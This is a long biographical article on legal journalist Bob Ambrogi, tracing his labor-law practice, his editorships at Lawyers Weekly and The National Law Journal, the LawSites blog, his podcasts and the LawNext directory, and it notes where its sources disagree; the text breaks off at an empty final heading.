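# Bob Ambrogi: Career of a Lawyer, Legal Editor and Publisher of LawSites and LawNext

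## From journalism to law school, labor law and legal newspapers

Robert J. "Bob" Ambrogi is a Massachusetts lawyer and journalist who has written about technology for lawyers since the 1990s. He writes the blog LawSites, hosts the podcast LawNext and works part-time as executive director of the Massachusetts Newspaper Publishers Association, according to *Bob Ambrogi*, a profile by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. Earlier he made his name as an editor in the legal trade press, which consists of newspapers, wire services and websites that cover courts, cases and the business of law for lawyers. Lawyers read these papers for court rulings and dockets that general newspapers leave out, and in many places one paper is the local legal market's newspaper of record.

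Most of what is known about those years comes from biographies and blog posts that Ambrogi wrote over two decades. The outline is consistent across them, but some dates differ.

### An adviser's suggestion

Ambrogi majored in journalism at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and wrote for several local newspapers as a student. He took a year off to work as a community organizer in a poor city neighborhood through VISTA, a federal anti-poverty program. That year he started a community newspaper, which he continued to publish for a year after graduating in 1976. He told this story in *Journalist Q&A with Bob Ambrogi*, an interview on the website of WordRake, an editing-software company. Victor Li adds in his ABA Journal profile, *Robert Ambrogi's blog points lawyers to tech's opportunities (podcast)*, that the paper was in Springfield and that Ambrogi worked a second job to pay the bills.

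Since the paper made no money, Ambrogi decided to go back to school for a master's degree in journalism and asked his old adviser for a reference. The adviser thought this was a waste of time because Ambrogi already knew how to report and write, and said he would do better to study something that explained how the world worked. Ambrogi guessed political science or sociology, but the adviser meant law, because it underlies almost everything a journalist covers, from government and crime to business and family matters. Ambrogi had never considered studying law. He earned his law degree at Boston College in 1980, and *Robert J. Ambrogi*, an alumni notice in BC Law Magazine, lists him in that class.

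### Labor lawyer in Massachusetts and the Virgin Islands

Ambrogi went to law school to become a better reporter, but he first worked as a labor lawyer. The website of the Law Office of Robert J. Ambrogi lists his early jobs, beginning with the Massachusetts Labor Relations Commission, a state agency that handled disputes between public employers and unions. He was a staff attorney there and also a hearing officer, who takes evidence and hears arguments in contested cases.

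He then moved to the U.S. Virgin Islands, where he was chief counsel to the Public Employees Relations Board, which handles labor relations for the territory's government workers, and to the Virgin Islands Department of Labor. A chief counsel is an agency's senior lawyer, so his work shifted from hearing disputes to advising the agencies responsible for them. Finally, he ran his own office in St. Thomas, where he took labor and employment cases, civil litigation, and administrative and civil rights matters. All of this took place between 1980 and 1987.

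### Lawyers Weekly

Ambrogi returned to journalism in 1987 to edit Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly, the main paper of Lawyers Weekly Publications in Boston. Sam Spencer, for many years the company's publisher and chief executive, "lured me away from my law practice," Ambrogi (2010) wrote in *Legal Publisher's New Life*. According to Li, Ambrogi also edited its Rhode Island sister paper.

The owner, J. Edward Pawlick, was a lawyer who had started the Massachusetts paper in 1972. Minnesota Lawyer's *Founder of Lawyers Weekly chain dies at 80* (2007), by another editor who got his start under Pawlick, describes the first product as a newsletter Pawlick typed in his kitchen. When Dolan Media of Minneapolis bought the company in 2004, it had 14 newspapers with a combined circulation of nearly 93,000. They reached about 15 percent of American lawyers, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Dolan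 Media Acquires 14 Newspapers, Websites Of Lawyers Weekly* (2004).

Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly served the state's practicing lawyers. Its staples, according to a page by the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, *Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly*, are decisions of the state and federal courts in Massachusetts, changes to court rules, verdicts and settlements, and notices of lawyers disciplined. Ambrogi's *In Memoriam* (2007) recalls that Pawlick wanted stories tied directly to the practice and business of law, arranged so that a busy reader could quickly see why they mattered. Pawlick also stayed out of public view and let his editors represent the paper.

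That made Ambrogi a figure in the state's legal profession. As editor, he chaired the Massachusetts Bar Association's committee on relations among judges, lawyers and the press, and in 1990 he moderated a debate between candidates for governor. The association also gave him its President's Award, according to his LawNext biography for his work at the paper "in service to the legal profession." The year of the award is uncertain. His law-office website gives 1994 in its narrative but 1993 in its list of honors. The LawNext biography gives 1993, as does *Yankee Quill winners reflect on past, today's state of news*, Goodman's report on a later journalism award. Goodman may well have taken the date from Ambrogi's own biography, but 1993 has the better support.

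Pawlick's next project was a national paper, Lawyers Weekly USA, later renamed Lawyers USA. Ambrogi explained the reasoning behind it in LawNext's *Thoughts on the Closing of Lawyers USA* (2013). The vast majority of lawyers worked alone or in small firms, but no national newspaper was written for them; The National Law Journal, the main national title, was meant for larger firms. Legal papers had mostly stayed local because most law was state law. By the early 1990s, federal law was becoming dominant in fields such as employment and the environment, and uniform laws were taking hold elsewhere, so small-firm lawyers in Ohio and Virginia could use more of the same legal news than before.

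Ambrogi usually calls himself the paper's founding editor. In the 2013 post, he specified that it had two founding editors-in-chief, an arrangement he thought "bizarre." The other editor was in charge of case reports, and he was in charge of news and features.

He has also given two dates for the launch. The 2007 and 2013 posts give 1994, while *Lawyers Weekly Cuts Boston Staff, Papers* (Ambrogi, 2008) gives 1992. Neither fits easily with the rest of his account, because he says he stayed at the national paper for about a year and stopped working for Pawlick in 1994, which would put his start at the paper around 1993.

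He left because he and Pawlick disagreed about the paper's purpose. Pawlick wanted it to carry his political views, which Ambrogi described as somewhere between right-wing and libertarian. Pawlick later ran a website campaigning against gay marriage. In 2007, Ambrogi still wrote of his "great respect for him as a newspaperman," and he still believed in the paper's original idea. Dolan cut the paper from every other week to monthly in 2008 and closed it in 2013, when its paid circulation had reportedly fallen below 5,000. Ambrogi thought the internet had made the print edition an anachronism, but admitted that this did not explain why the paper had struggled from the start.

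### Back to practice, 1994 to 1999

When Ambrogi introduced himself to readers of the legal news site Above the Law, he wrote that after the Boston paper he "went back to practicing on my own again" before he joined ALM. Li, by contrast, writes that Ambrogi seized the chance to edit in 1987 and "never looked back." Ambrogi's bar association work supports his own account. Between 1994 and 2000 he sat on committees or councils for dispute resolution, small-firm management and labor law, and edited the labor section's newsletter, as a working employment lawyer with a small office would. During this period he also began a column and a newsletter about the internet for lawyers.

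Ambrogi still did some newspaper work. In 1998 and 1999 he was acting publisher of the Idaho Business Review, which Dolan Media had just bought. Spencer, who had moved to Dolan, brought him in.

### ALM and The National Law Journal

In 1999 Ambrogi joined American Lawyer Media, or ALM, in New York. The company had taken its current form in 1997, when investors tied to the merchant bank Wasserstein Perella bought two legal publishers, one for $63.0 million and the other for $203.2 million, and combined them, according to American Lawyer Media's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2002). ALM was much larger than Lawyers Weekly, with 870 employees and sales of $121.5 million in 1998, according to the company history *American Lawyer Media Holdings, Inc*.

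By his own account, Ambrogi's first task there was to build the ALM News Service, a daily wire service that reported legal news and cases from all 50 states. He later became editorial director of the Litigation Services Division and editor-in-chief of The National Law Journal, a weekly founded in 1979. ALM called it the nation's largest-selling legal newspaper and put its circulation at 30,000 at the end of 2001, with perhaps 150,000 readers counting those who read shared copies.

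The division sold information to lawyers who try cases. Besides the newspaper, it published directories of expert witnesses and reports of jury verdicts and settlements, which help lawyers estimate what a claim is worth. In July 2001 ALM redesigned the newspaper for the same readers, narrowing its audience from larger firms in general to trial lawyers. Writers Write's *ALM Launches Redesigned National Law Journal* (2001) reported that ALM added a section of case digests and a national docket of new filings and upcoming trials, and announced two research websites to go with them.

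Accounts differ on the order of Ambrogi's jobs at ALM. He told WordRake that the news service came before the division. Li writes that he started as editorial director and then took over the newspaper, and doesn't mention the news service. On Above the Law, Ambrogi wrote that he was "both" editor and editorial director. The order he gave WordRake fits the company's history better. ALM bought its New York verdict publisher in May 2000 and its California one in January 2001, so the division can hardly have existed in its later shape when he arrived in 1999. The two senior posts probably overlapped, but it is unclear for how long. ABA Journal's *LawSites*, a directory entry for his blog, also lists a job that his usual biographies leave out, publisher of the Connecticut Law Tribune, a small ALM weekly.

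Ambrogi's statement that his division encompassed Law.com may not be accurate. In July 1999 ALM agreed to hand its websites to Law.com, which would own and operate them, according to Writers Write's *Law.com and American Lawyer Media Announce Agreement* (1999). ALM did not announce that it was taking the business back until May 2002, when it said Law.com would become a separate division in San Francisco, according to Writers Write's *American Lawyer Media To Integrate Law.com Content* (2002). The annual report for 2001 lists three other websites under the Litigation Services Division and describes Law.com as an affiliate that licensed ALM's articles. Ambrogi could have supplied and overseen material that ran on Law.com without the site belonging to his division.

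Ambrogi helped plan for it, according to LexBlog's *Bob Ambrogi*, an account of a phone call with him by Kevin O'Keefe, the founder of the legal blogging company. O'Keefe writes that in 1999 and 2000 Ambrogi was closely involved in working out how ALM's owners would use the company together with the Law.com name. The plans collapsed after internet stocks crashed in March 2000, and Ambrogi had to dismiss friends who had mortgages and families. He took pride in helping them find new work. ALM's accounts show a slower decline. Revenue rose to $154.5 million in 2000, then fell to $145.8 million in 2001, when the company set aside about $2.0 million for restructuring, mostly severance pay. O'Keefe does not specify whether the people Ambrogi dismissed worked for ALM or for Law.com.

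Many profiles of Ambrogi repeat a claim based on his National Law Journal post. His law-office website calls him "the only person ever" to hold the top editorial positions at both national legal newspapers, and O'Keefe and the ABA Journal repeat this. Another version of the same biography more cautiously refers to the "two leading" national papers. The claim is plausible, since Lawyers Weekly USA lasted only about twenty years and cannot have had many editors. But it is his own claim, and he shared the top position at Lawyers Weekly USA.

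### Leaving New York

Ambrogi told O'Keefe that he left ALM because his family was in New England and the commute to New York had become too hard. The date he left is less certain. *The Year's Most Laudable Web Site Launches*, a column from November 2002, identifies him only as "a lawyer in Rockport, Mass.," with no ALM title, but the surviving copy dates from 2005 and he may have revised the byline. In mid-2003 he was contributing to other publications. A LawNext post from that time links to his article for Influence on lobbying in Massachusetts, which ranked 13th in population and third in spending on lobbyists.

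Ambrogi had left the editorship of The National Law Journal by September 2003 at the latest, when he joined Jaffe Associates, a marketing consultancy for law firms. Zucker (2003) reported the move in ALM's newsletter, *Around The Firms*, and wrote that he had "headed up" the paper, which is outside confirmation that he held the post. The headline called him an "ALM Exec," so he may have kept some tie to the company until then. Most likely, he gave up the editorship by late 2002 and freelanced for some months.

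At Jaffe he was vice president of editorial services and ran WritersForLawyers.com, which matched law firms with experienced legal journalists who ghostwrote or polished articles, biographies, case studies and other material meant to bring in clients. In *New Direction for My Career*, Ambrogi (2003) said he particularly looked forward to helping firms start blogs. The company had no central office, and he could work from home in Rockport.

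His time at Jaffe was a brief step away from both of his professions. In the summer of 2004 he cut his hours to make room for media-law work, which fits his statement at Above the Law that he had been practicing again since that year. He left Jaffe in May 2005. In *For Me, Change of Course* (2005), he wrote that he wanted to choose his own projects without worrying about "professional conflicts or divided allegiances."

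## LawSites: from a print column about the internet to a blog on legal technology

Through most of these job changes, Ambrogi was also writing about the internet. He began in the mid-1990s, when he was practicing law on his own after leaving Lawyers Weekly. His interest "started selfishly," he told readers of Above the Law, because he wanted to run his practice more efficiently. He soon decided that other lawyers could use what he was learning.

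### The column and the newsletter

Ambrogi's *The Internet* (1995), the first installment of his syndicated column, is dated March 1995 and has the series title Lawyers.Online. Ambrogi asked lawyers to imagine getting court decisions within hours of release, along with statutes, bills, legal forms and pleadings, all free and in their own offices "no matter how small or remote." They could also consult experts anywhere in the world and reach many potential clients.

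The U.S. Supreme Court's opinions already went online on the day of decision, the federal appeals courts had followed, and anyone could search the U.S. Code for free. Ambrogi thought e-mail alone was reason enough for a lawyer to go online, since it saved the cost of faxing drafts. He warned that lawyers who stayed offline would soon be obsolete, and reported that some people expected free information to put the paid research services out of business within a decade.

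Ambrogi was less excited about particular products. For *First Look*, his September 1995 column, he tried the Microsoft Network, an online service that came with Windows 95, the day before it opened and again several days later. Its section for lawyers, The Law Office, took him some time to find, and nearly every folder in it was empty. The main exception was maritime law, where a Seattle firm had posted recent cases and a link to the Coast Guard's website, but users had to download separate software to follow the link.

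By then Ambrogi was also editing legal.online, a monthly newsletter that Legal Communications Ltd. of Philadelphia published on paper because hardly any lawyers were online. Each year he convened a panel of judges to give "Best of the Web for Lawyers" awards. According to LawSites' *A Special Thanks to Justia for Rescuing My Blog* (2010), the top prizes for research and general information always went to FindLaw, a free legal website run by a married couple, Tim Stanley and Stacy Stern.

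Ambrogi calls legal.online the first internet newsletter for lawyers, but the claim rests on his word, and he has dated the newsletter inconsistently. His Above the Law introduction, LawNext biography and law-office website all give 1994, while the 2010 post says it ran from 1995 to 1999 and an early post on LawNext also gives 1995. The later date has better support. Ambrogi wrote in LawSites (2022) that his column came first and led to the newsletter. Above the Law readers were told that the column also began in 1994, but the first column contradicts this. The column's bylines also support 1995, since the one from March 1995 doesn't mention a newsletter and the one from September does. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because both surviving copies give a phone number with the area code 978, which did not exist until 1997, so someone edited them later.

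### What had come true by 2012

Ambrogi expected to write the column for a couple of years, until everyone had figured out the internet, but he wrote it for 17 years. In his last column, which he reprinted on LawSites in 2012, he quoted the opening of the first and compared it with what lawyers had by then.

Much of what he predicted in 1995 had come true. By his account, lawyers could read every federal and state appellate opinion, the federal and state statutes, and many trial court opinions online for free. Blogs had become a new kind of legal reporting and scholarship, which he had not predicted. He wrote that a solo lawyer in a remote town now stood on the same footing as a big-firm lawyer in Manhattan.

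That last claim is hard to reconcile with his list of disappointments. The big commercial services were still in business and still supplied most treatises and practice guides, which explain the law and save hours of reading cases. Solo lawyers had to pay for them or go without. Ambrogi partly blamed lawyers, whose attempts to write free treatises together kept stalling for reasons he could not explain.

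He was more critical of governments. The federal courts charged the public to read case files through PACER, their electronic records system. He didn't think the fees were exorbitant, but he objected to any fee for records that taxpayers had already paid for. Some states had also handed control of their legal materials to private publishers. Ambrogi concluded that everyone should have a baseline of free access to the law, and that the internet did not yet provide it. He had already expressed doubts in December 1995, when he called online legal research "a promise waiting to be fulfilled" because the archives were short and hard to search.

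### Web Watch, the book and the blog

After he gave up the column, Ambrogi kept writing Web Watch, his column about websites, which ran in the trade magazine Law Technology News from 1999 to 2013. Its readers included law librarians. WisBlawg's *New Law Sites for 2004* (2004), from a University of Wisconsin law library blog, recommended his list of that year's useful new sites and said that many were new to its writer.

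Ambrogi's book about websites, *The Essential Guide to the Best (and Worst) Legal Sites on the Web*, came out of the same work. Its weakness was that it was printed, while websites kept changing. Li dates it to 2001, which fits the byline of a June 2001 column by Ambrogi that already credits him with the book. He also wrote a guide to the internet for Massachusetts lawyers.

On 19 November 2002 he started LawSites so that readers of the *Essential Guide* could keep up with new and changing sites. He was an early legal blogger, but he got the idea of using a blog from lawyers who already had one. In LawSites (2021) he named three, Denise Howell, Ernie Svenson and Tom Mighell, who had all started within the year before he did.

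The book had a second edition, which Ambrogi's law-office website mentions and a library catalogue lists as *The essential guide to the best (and worst) legal sites* (ALM Publishing, New York, 2004). Yet Ambrogi told the ABA Journal that he had thought it "foolish to try and do a second edition", and Li presents the blog as what he did instead. Perhaps Ambrogi did think so in 2002 and then changed his mind, or he forgot about the second edition when he spoke to Li in 2017. Either way, for its first few years the blog supplemented the book rather than replacing it.

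His early posts were mostly short notices about websites. In LawSites' *Laudable Web Site Launches in 2002* (2002), he suggested that 2002 might be remembered as the year of the blog. Of the new legal blogs, he thought only "a handful truly useful." Posts in 2003 announced a new site for a California appellate project and a blog by the author of a site on expert evidence.

### From websites to companies, ethics and lawsuits

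Ambrogi wrote in LawSites (2020) that the blog began by covering websites, moved on to legal technology and legal media more broadly, and eventually added legal ethics and innovation. He was partly following the market. In 2002 a legal website was usually a collection of documents or links, but companies increasingly sold their software through websites too, so someone who reviewed legal websites came to review software as well.

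An early example is FindLaw, which Thomson, the owner of Westlaw, had bought from Stanley and Stern in 2001. In a series of posts in 2005, Ambrogi argued that FindLaw's index of links had become so poor that lawyers might no longer be able to use it as a main resource, and he blamed Thomson. By 2010 he thought FindLaw had recovered, although it was now aimed more at consumers.

The blog came to cover ethics because ethics rules determine which products lawyers may use. When a firm stores its files in the cloud, another company holds its clients' secrets, so a bar association's opinion can determine whether a product has a market among lawyers. In November 2011, the posts on LawNext included one on two new ethics opinions favoring cloud computing and another on an online dispute-resolution service started by Tesla's former general counsel. The site now has a standing page on technology competence,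 the professional duty to keep up with the technology that lawyers use.

His recent reporting on companies draws on court filings as well as announcements. In *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, Ambrogi (2026) covered a dispute between Clio, which sells software to law firms, and ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup that closed in 2021 while Thomson Reuters was suing it for copyright infringement. In 2017, ROSS had paid another company $900,000 for a database of cases and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. The database later passed to Clio through three corporate deals. In June 2026, a ROSS co-founder wrote to Clio that ROSS was restarting and wanted the updates to resume. Clio refused, and in October it asked a federal court to declare that it owed ROSS nothing further.

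The dispute is partly about an e-mail exchange from February 2021, in which the database's owner at the time suggested that "we should pause invoicing" and ROSS agreed. ROSS argues that this paused the contract without ending it, while Clio argues that it concerned only the bills and that ROSS had already stopped paying. Ambrogi reported both interpretations, posted the complaint, and pointed out that Clio was not trying to stop ROSS from relaunching.

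He also still covers the business of law, as he did at Lawyers Weekly. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) presents billing data from more than 60,000 small and midsized firms that use one company's software. In the first half of 2026, 47.7 percent of them billed only by the hour and 10.3 percent only by flat fee. Flat fees were common for routine work, such as traffic and immigration cases, and rare in family law. Ambrogi noted that the company did not say how many of the firms were in each size group.

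### Eight years of posts

On the blog's eighth anniversary in November 2010, Ambrogi counted 2,375 posts on LawSites, or about 297 a year. He also wrote roughly 1,700 posts for Legal Blog Watch, 562 for his own Media Law blog and about 90 columns for Law Technology News over the same period. In total, he wrote more than 4,600 posts for the three blogs, about eleven a week, while also practicing law.

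Legal Blog Watch, a blog on Law.com, pointed readers to notable posts elsewhere. Ambrogi wrote for it from 2006 to 2010, first with the lawyer Carolyn Elefant and later with Bruce Carton, and posted there more often than on LawSites. Law.com paid him only for part-time work, and as the number of legal blogs grew, he could no longer keep up with them and serve his clients. ABA Journal's *Ambrogi Leaves Legal Blog Watch, His 'Greatest Gig' as a Writer* quotes his farewell: "Something had to give." LawSites had joined Law.com's blog network soon after the network launched in 2004. In *Business of Law will be winding down its blog network* (2014), the ABA Journal reported that the network would close that year.

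### The near-closure in 2010 and the changes of host

LawSites almost ended in 2010. Ambrogi wrote it with Google's Blogger, which sent the pages to a server outside Google. When Google announced that Blogger would stop supporting outside servers, he had to move eight years of posts or start again. In March he asked publicly whether he should shut the blog down. He worried mainly that a new address would break the links from other sites that helped readers and search engines find his posts.

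He also said he would probably close Media Law, but changed his mind within about a week. He explained in LawSites' *My Media Law Blog Has Moved* (2010) that Blogger's staff had made a tool that moved the blog and redirected its old links. He still expected to lose subscribers whose feeds pointed to the old address.

After selling FindLaw, Stanley and Stern had founded Justia, which publishes free legal information and builds websites for lawyers. Stanley offered to move LawSites to WordPress and redesign it at no charge. Ambrogi hesitated because he disliked taking anything for free, but he accepted, and Justia's staff worked on the move for more than a month. Ambrogi announced the new site in *This Blog Is Moving* (2010) on the last day before Blogger's service ended.

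Justia hosted LawSites for the next eight years, also for free. This was a substantial gift from a company in the field Ambrogi covered. He disclosed it immediately and repeatedly, but in the same post that thanked Justia, he told readers they could hire it to build their own websites. The arrangement is relevant to his later praise of the company.

In 2018 he moved the blog to LexBlog, where he had just become publisher and editor-in-chief. The transfer began in January and ended around June. In LawSites (2018) he blamed the delays partly on the blog's age and partly on code for advertisements that Above the Law sold on the site. He moved the blog back to Justia in 2021, after leaving LexBlog.

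### Six tests for a product

Above the Law had hired Ambrogi in 2016 to write a Monday column, This Week in Legal Tech. In the first one, that June, he set out six beliefs about what makes a legal technology product succeed. They can serve as tests:

1. The product should make lawyers more profitable or more powerful, and the best ones do both. For lawyers in public service, "profit" can mean serving more clients.
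2. It should just work. A lawyer shouldn't have to wrestle with it or puzzle over the screen.
3. It should fill a need or solve a problem.
4. Cheap is good and free is better. A company may charge a fair price, but it should not hide fees or charge more just because the customers are lawyers.
5. The company should know what others have tried before. Ambrogi was tired of false claims that a product was the first of its kind, though he introduced himself in the same column as founder of the "first-ever" internet newsletter for lawyers.
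6. The company's top executives should meet lawyers face to face and listen to them, and not leave this to the sales staff.

He had applied some of these standards long before he wrote them down. In 1995, he complained that the Microsoft Network tried to disconnect him when he closed a window to go back a page.

Deciding whether a product fills a need can take a lot of work, as a more recent example shows. In *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, Ambrogi (2026) reported on a citator, a tool that tells lawyers whether later courts have overruled or weakened a decision. Filevine, which makes software for managing legal work, had added one to its AI system, along with a checker for invented citations and altered quotations. Lawyers already had two well-known citators, Shepard's from LexisNexis and KeyCite from Thomson Reuters, which raised the question of whether they needed another.

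Filevine's product manager pointed Ambrogi to evidence that they did. The law librarian Paul Hellyer had examined 357 instances where at least one of three citators reported that a later case had treated an earlier one negatively. All three agreed on only 53, or 15 percent. Hellyer put the overall failure rate at 33 percent for Shepard's and 38 percent for KeyCite. The product manager had also looked up one case himself and found 28 negative treatments on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41 percent.

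Ambrogi also argued that any software that drafts legal documents now needs a citator. Lawyers once checked citations at the end of their research, but AI can invent a case while it drafts a brief. On this evidence there is a need for Filevine's product, but it is unclear whether the product meets it. Hellyer's 2018 study covers other companies' products, and the claim that Filevine's citator equals or beats them comes from Filevine's chief executive.

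### Honors

Most of the honors for Ambrogi's technology writing came from the ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine. It put LawSites on the Blawg 100, its annual list of the best legal blogs, in 2007, 2009, 2010 and 2011, according to his own biography. In 2012 it made the blog one of the first members of its Blawg 100 Hall of Fame. Legal Blog Watch made the list in 2008 and 2009, and in 2009 the magazine called it "often first on the legal news scene." In its directory entry for LawSites, the magazine wrote that Ambrogi "kicks the tires" of new sites to see whether they work for practicing lawyers.

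In 2011 the legal research company Fastcase named Ambrogi to its first Fastcase 50, a list of innovators and leaders in law. He credits the blog for his selection. He also wrote about Fastcase. In 2017 the ABA Journal named him a Legal Rebels Trailblazer for showing lawyers what technology could do for them.

### AI, from 2017 to 2026

In the interview for that last honor, Ambrogi told Li that stories about robots scared many lawyers, but that AI would "supplement and enhance a lawyer's work." He expected adoption to be slow, as it had been with the internet. By September 2026, 94 percent of the more than 500 firms in a survey by the International Legal Technology Association were using or exploring generative AI, up from 80 percent a year earlier, as Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*. The most popular product was Microsoft 365 Copilot, at 76 percent,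 far ahead of Harvey and CoCounsel, two products built for lawyers. Firms mostly used AI for first drafts, research, summaries and meeting notes, which fits his 2017 prediction, though a survey of tools cannot show what will happen to lawyers' jobs. Ambrogi also noticed that the survey's names for the versions of Copilot did not match Microsoft's, which made some of the deployment results hard to interpret.

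A month later, in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) reported that Microsoft had become the fourth big AI company in five months to offer a legal product, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He thought Microsoft's advantage was that lawyers already work in Word. Microsoft said that early users had kept about seven in ten of the edits its tool suggested, and it cited high scores from its own evaluations. Ambrogi added that it had released no results on any independent legal benchmark. In September, OpenAI had announced 26 plugins from legal technology companies but named only four of the companies. Ambrogi (2026) wrote in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* that he had asked for the full list and got no answer.

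## Podcasts, LexBlog and the LawNext business

Ambrogi started podcasting less than three years after he began blogging. For 13 years he worked unpaid on a show that other people produced. In 2018 he started his own podcast, and he and his son later built a company around it and the blog. The company sells advertising, directory listings and press releases to the legal technology companies he reports on.

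### Lawyer2Lawyer, 2005 to 2018

Two Boston-area veterans of broadcast news, Lu Ann Reeb and Scott Hess, founded the Legal Talk Network to record interviews with lawyers. In 2005 they proposed that Ambrogi and J. Craig Williams, a trial lawyer in Newport Beach, California, host a weekly show about legal news. Both men blogged on Law.com's network at the time. According to LawSites (2018), the first episode came out on 31 August 2005, with the new president of the American Bar Association and the law professor Erwin Chemerinsky as guests. The hosts called the show Coast2Coast because they lived on opposite coasts and had different politics. They renamed it Lawyer2Lawyer after a paranormal radio show with nearly the same name sent them a cease-and-desist letter.

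Episodes usually paired lawyers with opposing views on an issue in the news, according to the ABA Journal directory entry *Lawyer 2 Lawyer*. In 2017 the topics included presidential pardons, sanctuary cities and the legal rights of animals. Each show ran about half an hour, which Williams said was roughly the length of a commute.

Legal Talk Network's *Lawyer 2 Lawyer Says Farewell to Bob Ambrogi* (2018) describes how the show was made. The producer, Kate Nutting, found most of the guests and wrote a script with introductions and questions. For the sound check, guests said what they had eaten for breakfast, and Ambrogi's greatest regret about the show was that he never kept a list of their answers. Everyone talked over Skype, and the engineers recorded each voice on its own track so that they could separate people who talked over each other.

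Williams had seen podcasting as a way to get noticed, and said it brought him some cases from outside his area. Ambrogi started it as an experiment and kept going because it was fun. He said he never made any money from it, though the show had sponsors, most consistently the practice-management company Clio.

According to Ambrogi's biography, the show won best legal podcast in the Blawg Review Awards for 2005 and in the Blawggies, another set of legal blogging awards, every year from 2006 to 2009. It also won the ABA Journal's readers' choice award for legal podcasts in 2008.

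The biography also calls it the longest continuously running legal podcast, but in November 2012, when the Legal Talk Network was closing, LawSites' *Lawyer2Lawyer the Final Podcast* (2012) announced that week's show as the last. Ambrogi put the audience at about 80,000 regular listeners a month. Lawgical, a legal marketing and software company, bought the network in 2013, and its chief executive persuaded him to stay. It is unclear how long the show was off the air, if it was at all.

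The new owners also talked him into co-hosting a second show, Law Technology Now, with his friend Monica Bay. He left both in August 2018, after 586 episodes of Lawyer2Lawyer by his own count. By then he was most interested in innovation. He wanted to be able to record an interview on the day news broke, to learn production, to own his show and to make some money from it.

He still worked with the network occasionally. In February 2019 he hosted a startup contest in Chicago where 15 finalists each had three minutes to pitch, according to Legal Talk Network's list of his episodes. He returned to Lawyer2Lawyer in September 2025 for its 20th anniversary.

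### LexBlog, 2018 to 2020

By the time he left Lawyer2Lawyer, Ambrogi had a part-time job at LexBlog, the legal blogging company founded by his friend Kevin O'Keefe. He announced the job on 21 December 2017 and started on 1 January 2018 as publisher and editor-in-chief of a new publishing arm.

In his announcement, LawSites (2017), Ambrogi wrote that he was worried about legal media. The newspapers were closing, cutting staff or putting their coverage behind paywalls. Newer publishers mainly wanted law firms and vendors to pay for coverage or to have articles published, a model known as "pay to play." Blogs were free, growing in number and covered almost every legal topic, but lawyers had no easy way to find the posts that mattered to them.

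He hoped to solve that by building a legal news network out of blogs. In *#LegalTechLives with Robert Ambrogi, lawyer and legal journalist*, he told Chisling (2018) that his staff would collect posts and select the best, along with videos and other material. He said LexBlog alone hosted some 15,000 active bloggers. O'Keefe, announcing the hire for LexBlog, wrote that these bloggers produced nearly as many pieces a day as The New York Times. Until then their posts had been a byproduct of selling blogs to law firms, and he wanted to make them "a force in legal publishing."

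In *The Key to Successful Legal Blogging*, Lamport (2019), an outside observer, called the hire one of the most interesting developments in an industry whose big publishers were struggling.

Ambrogi held the job for less than three years. In November 2020, LawSites reported that he was no longer with LexBlog "in a formal role," without giving a date or a reason. The dates in a later anniversary post, 2018 to 2021, are for LexBlog's hosting of his blog, which continued for some months after he left. He and LexBlog remained on good terms. In 2022 LexBlog still hosted his Legaltech Monitor, a site that collects other people's writing on legal technology. He had hoped to do the same for all of law.

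### LawNext and Legaltech Week

Ambrogi launched the LawNext podcast in July 2018, while he was still at LexBlog. In his introduction, Ambrogi (2018) promised interviews with the innovators and entrepreneurs changing the legal industry, including startup founders, law firms with new business models and people working to make legal help easier to get. His son Ben produced and engineered the podcast.

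The first guest was Nicole Bradick, chief executive of Theory and Principle, which designs and builds legal technology. She and Ambrogi discussed how developers get from a problem to a prototype, what makes legal technology good or bad, and why she thought technology could not solve everything. The next two episodes covered Westlaw Edge, a research service, and Casetext, a research startup, according to CodeX's *Catching Up!* (2018), a news post from Stanford's legal technology center. Ambrogi had planned on 20 to 25 minutes an episode, but one of the first ran to 50 because, he said, the guest was so interesting that "I couldn't shut her up."

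LawNext later also had guests from outside technology companies. On 27 April 2026 it released a 44-minute conversation with Rachel Shields Williams, president of the Legal Marketing Association and director of client intelligence at the law firm Sidley Austin. They recorded it at the association's annual meeting in New Orleans. According to the show notes on ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Headnote*, they discussed how AI was changing legal marketers' work. Earlier that year Williams had received an ALM award named after Monica Bay, Ambrogi's former co-host.

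His other podcast, Legaltech Week, became a journalists' roundtable in May 2020. Legaltech Week (2020) lists five panelists for the first discussion, including the editors of Legal IT Insider, Legaltech News and Above the Law. They discussed the security of video calls and a California plan for a regulatory sandbox, which would let companies test legal services that the usual rules forbid. According to *Join Us Friday for Another Live Recording* (Ambrogi, 2020), Ambrogi recorded the show on Fridays as a free Zoom webinar and took audience questions.

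One of the first panelists, Nicole Black, wrote a column on legal technology but also worked for MyCase, a practice-management company that had sponsored LawNext. The show notes listed her position at MyCase.

### The product directory

In February 2022 Ambrogi launched his own product, the LawNext Legal Technology Directory. Its publisher is LawNext Media Inc., which he founded with Ben, who also ran a podcast production company. Justia, the blog's host, helped develop the directory. LawSites' *I Am Proud to Announce the Launch* (2022) explained that lawyers faced a glut of similar products with few trustworthy guides. General software review sites did not understand the legal market, while existing legal directories covered only part of it, charged for access or gave few details.

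LawNext's *About Us* puts the market at 4,000 products or more. The directory covers products for law firms, companies, governments, legal aid groups and consumers. Lawyers can browse by category or by task, such as contract drafting, and read user reviews and news coverage next to each company's own description.

Any vendor can add a basic listing to the directory for free, with screenshots and videos, and send potential customers to it. In the second version of the directory, which Ambrogi released in October 2022, free listings showed news only from LawSites. Paid listings drew on all the directory's news sources and could include the company's own blog, and reviewers could send paying vendors private feedback.

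The software ranked products within a category based partly on their reviews and on how completely the vendor had filled in the listing. One sponsor per category could appear above all other listings, according to LawSites' *Thrilled to Announce the New and Improved Version 2.0* (2022).

LawNext also uses Ambrogi's name to market the directory. *Expand your pipeline, free of charge*, its page for vendors, promotes his "30-year reputation for objectivity and honesty."

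### What companies pay for

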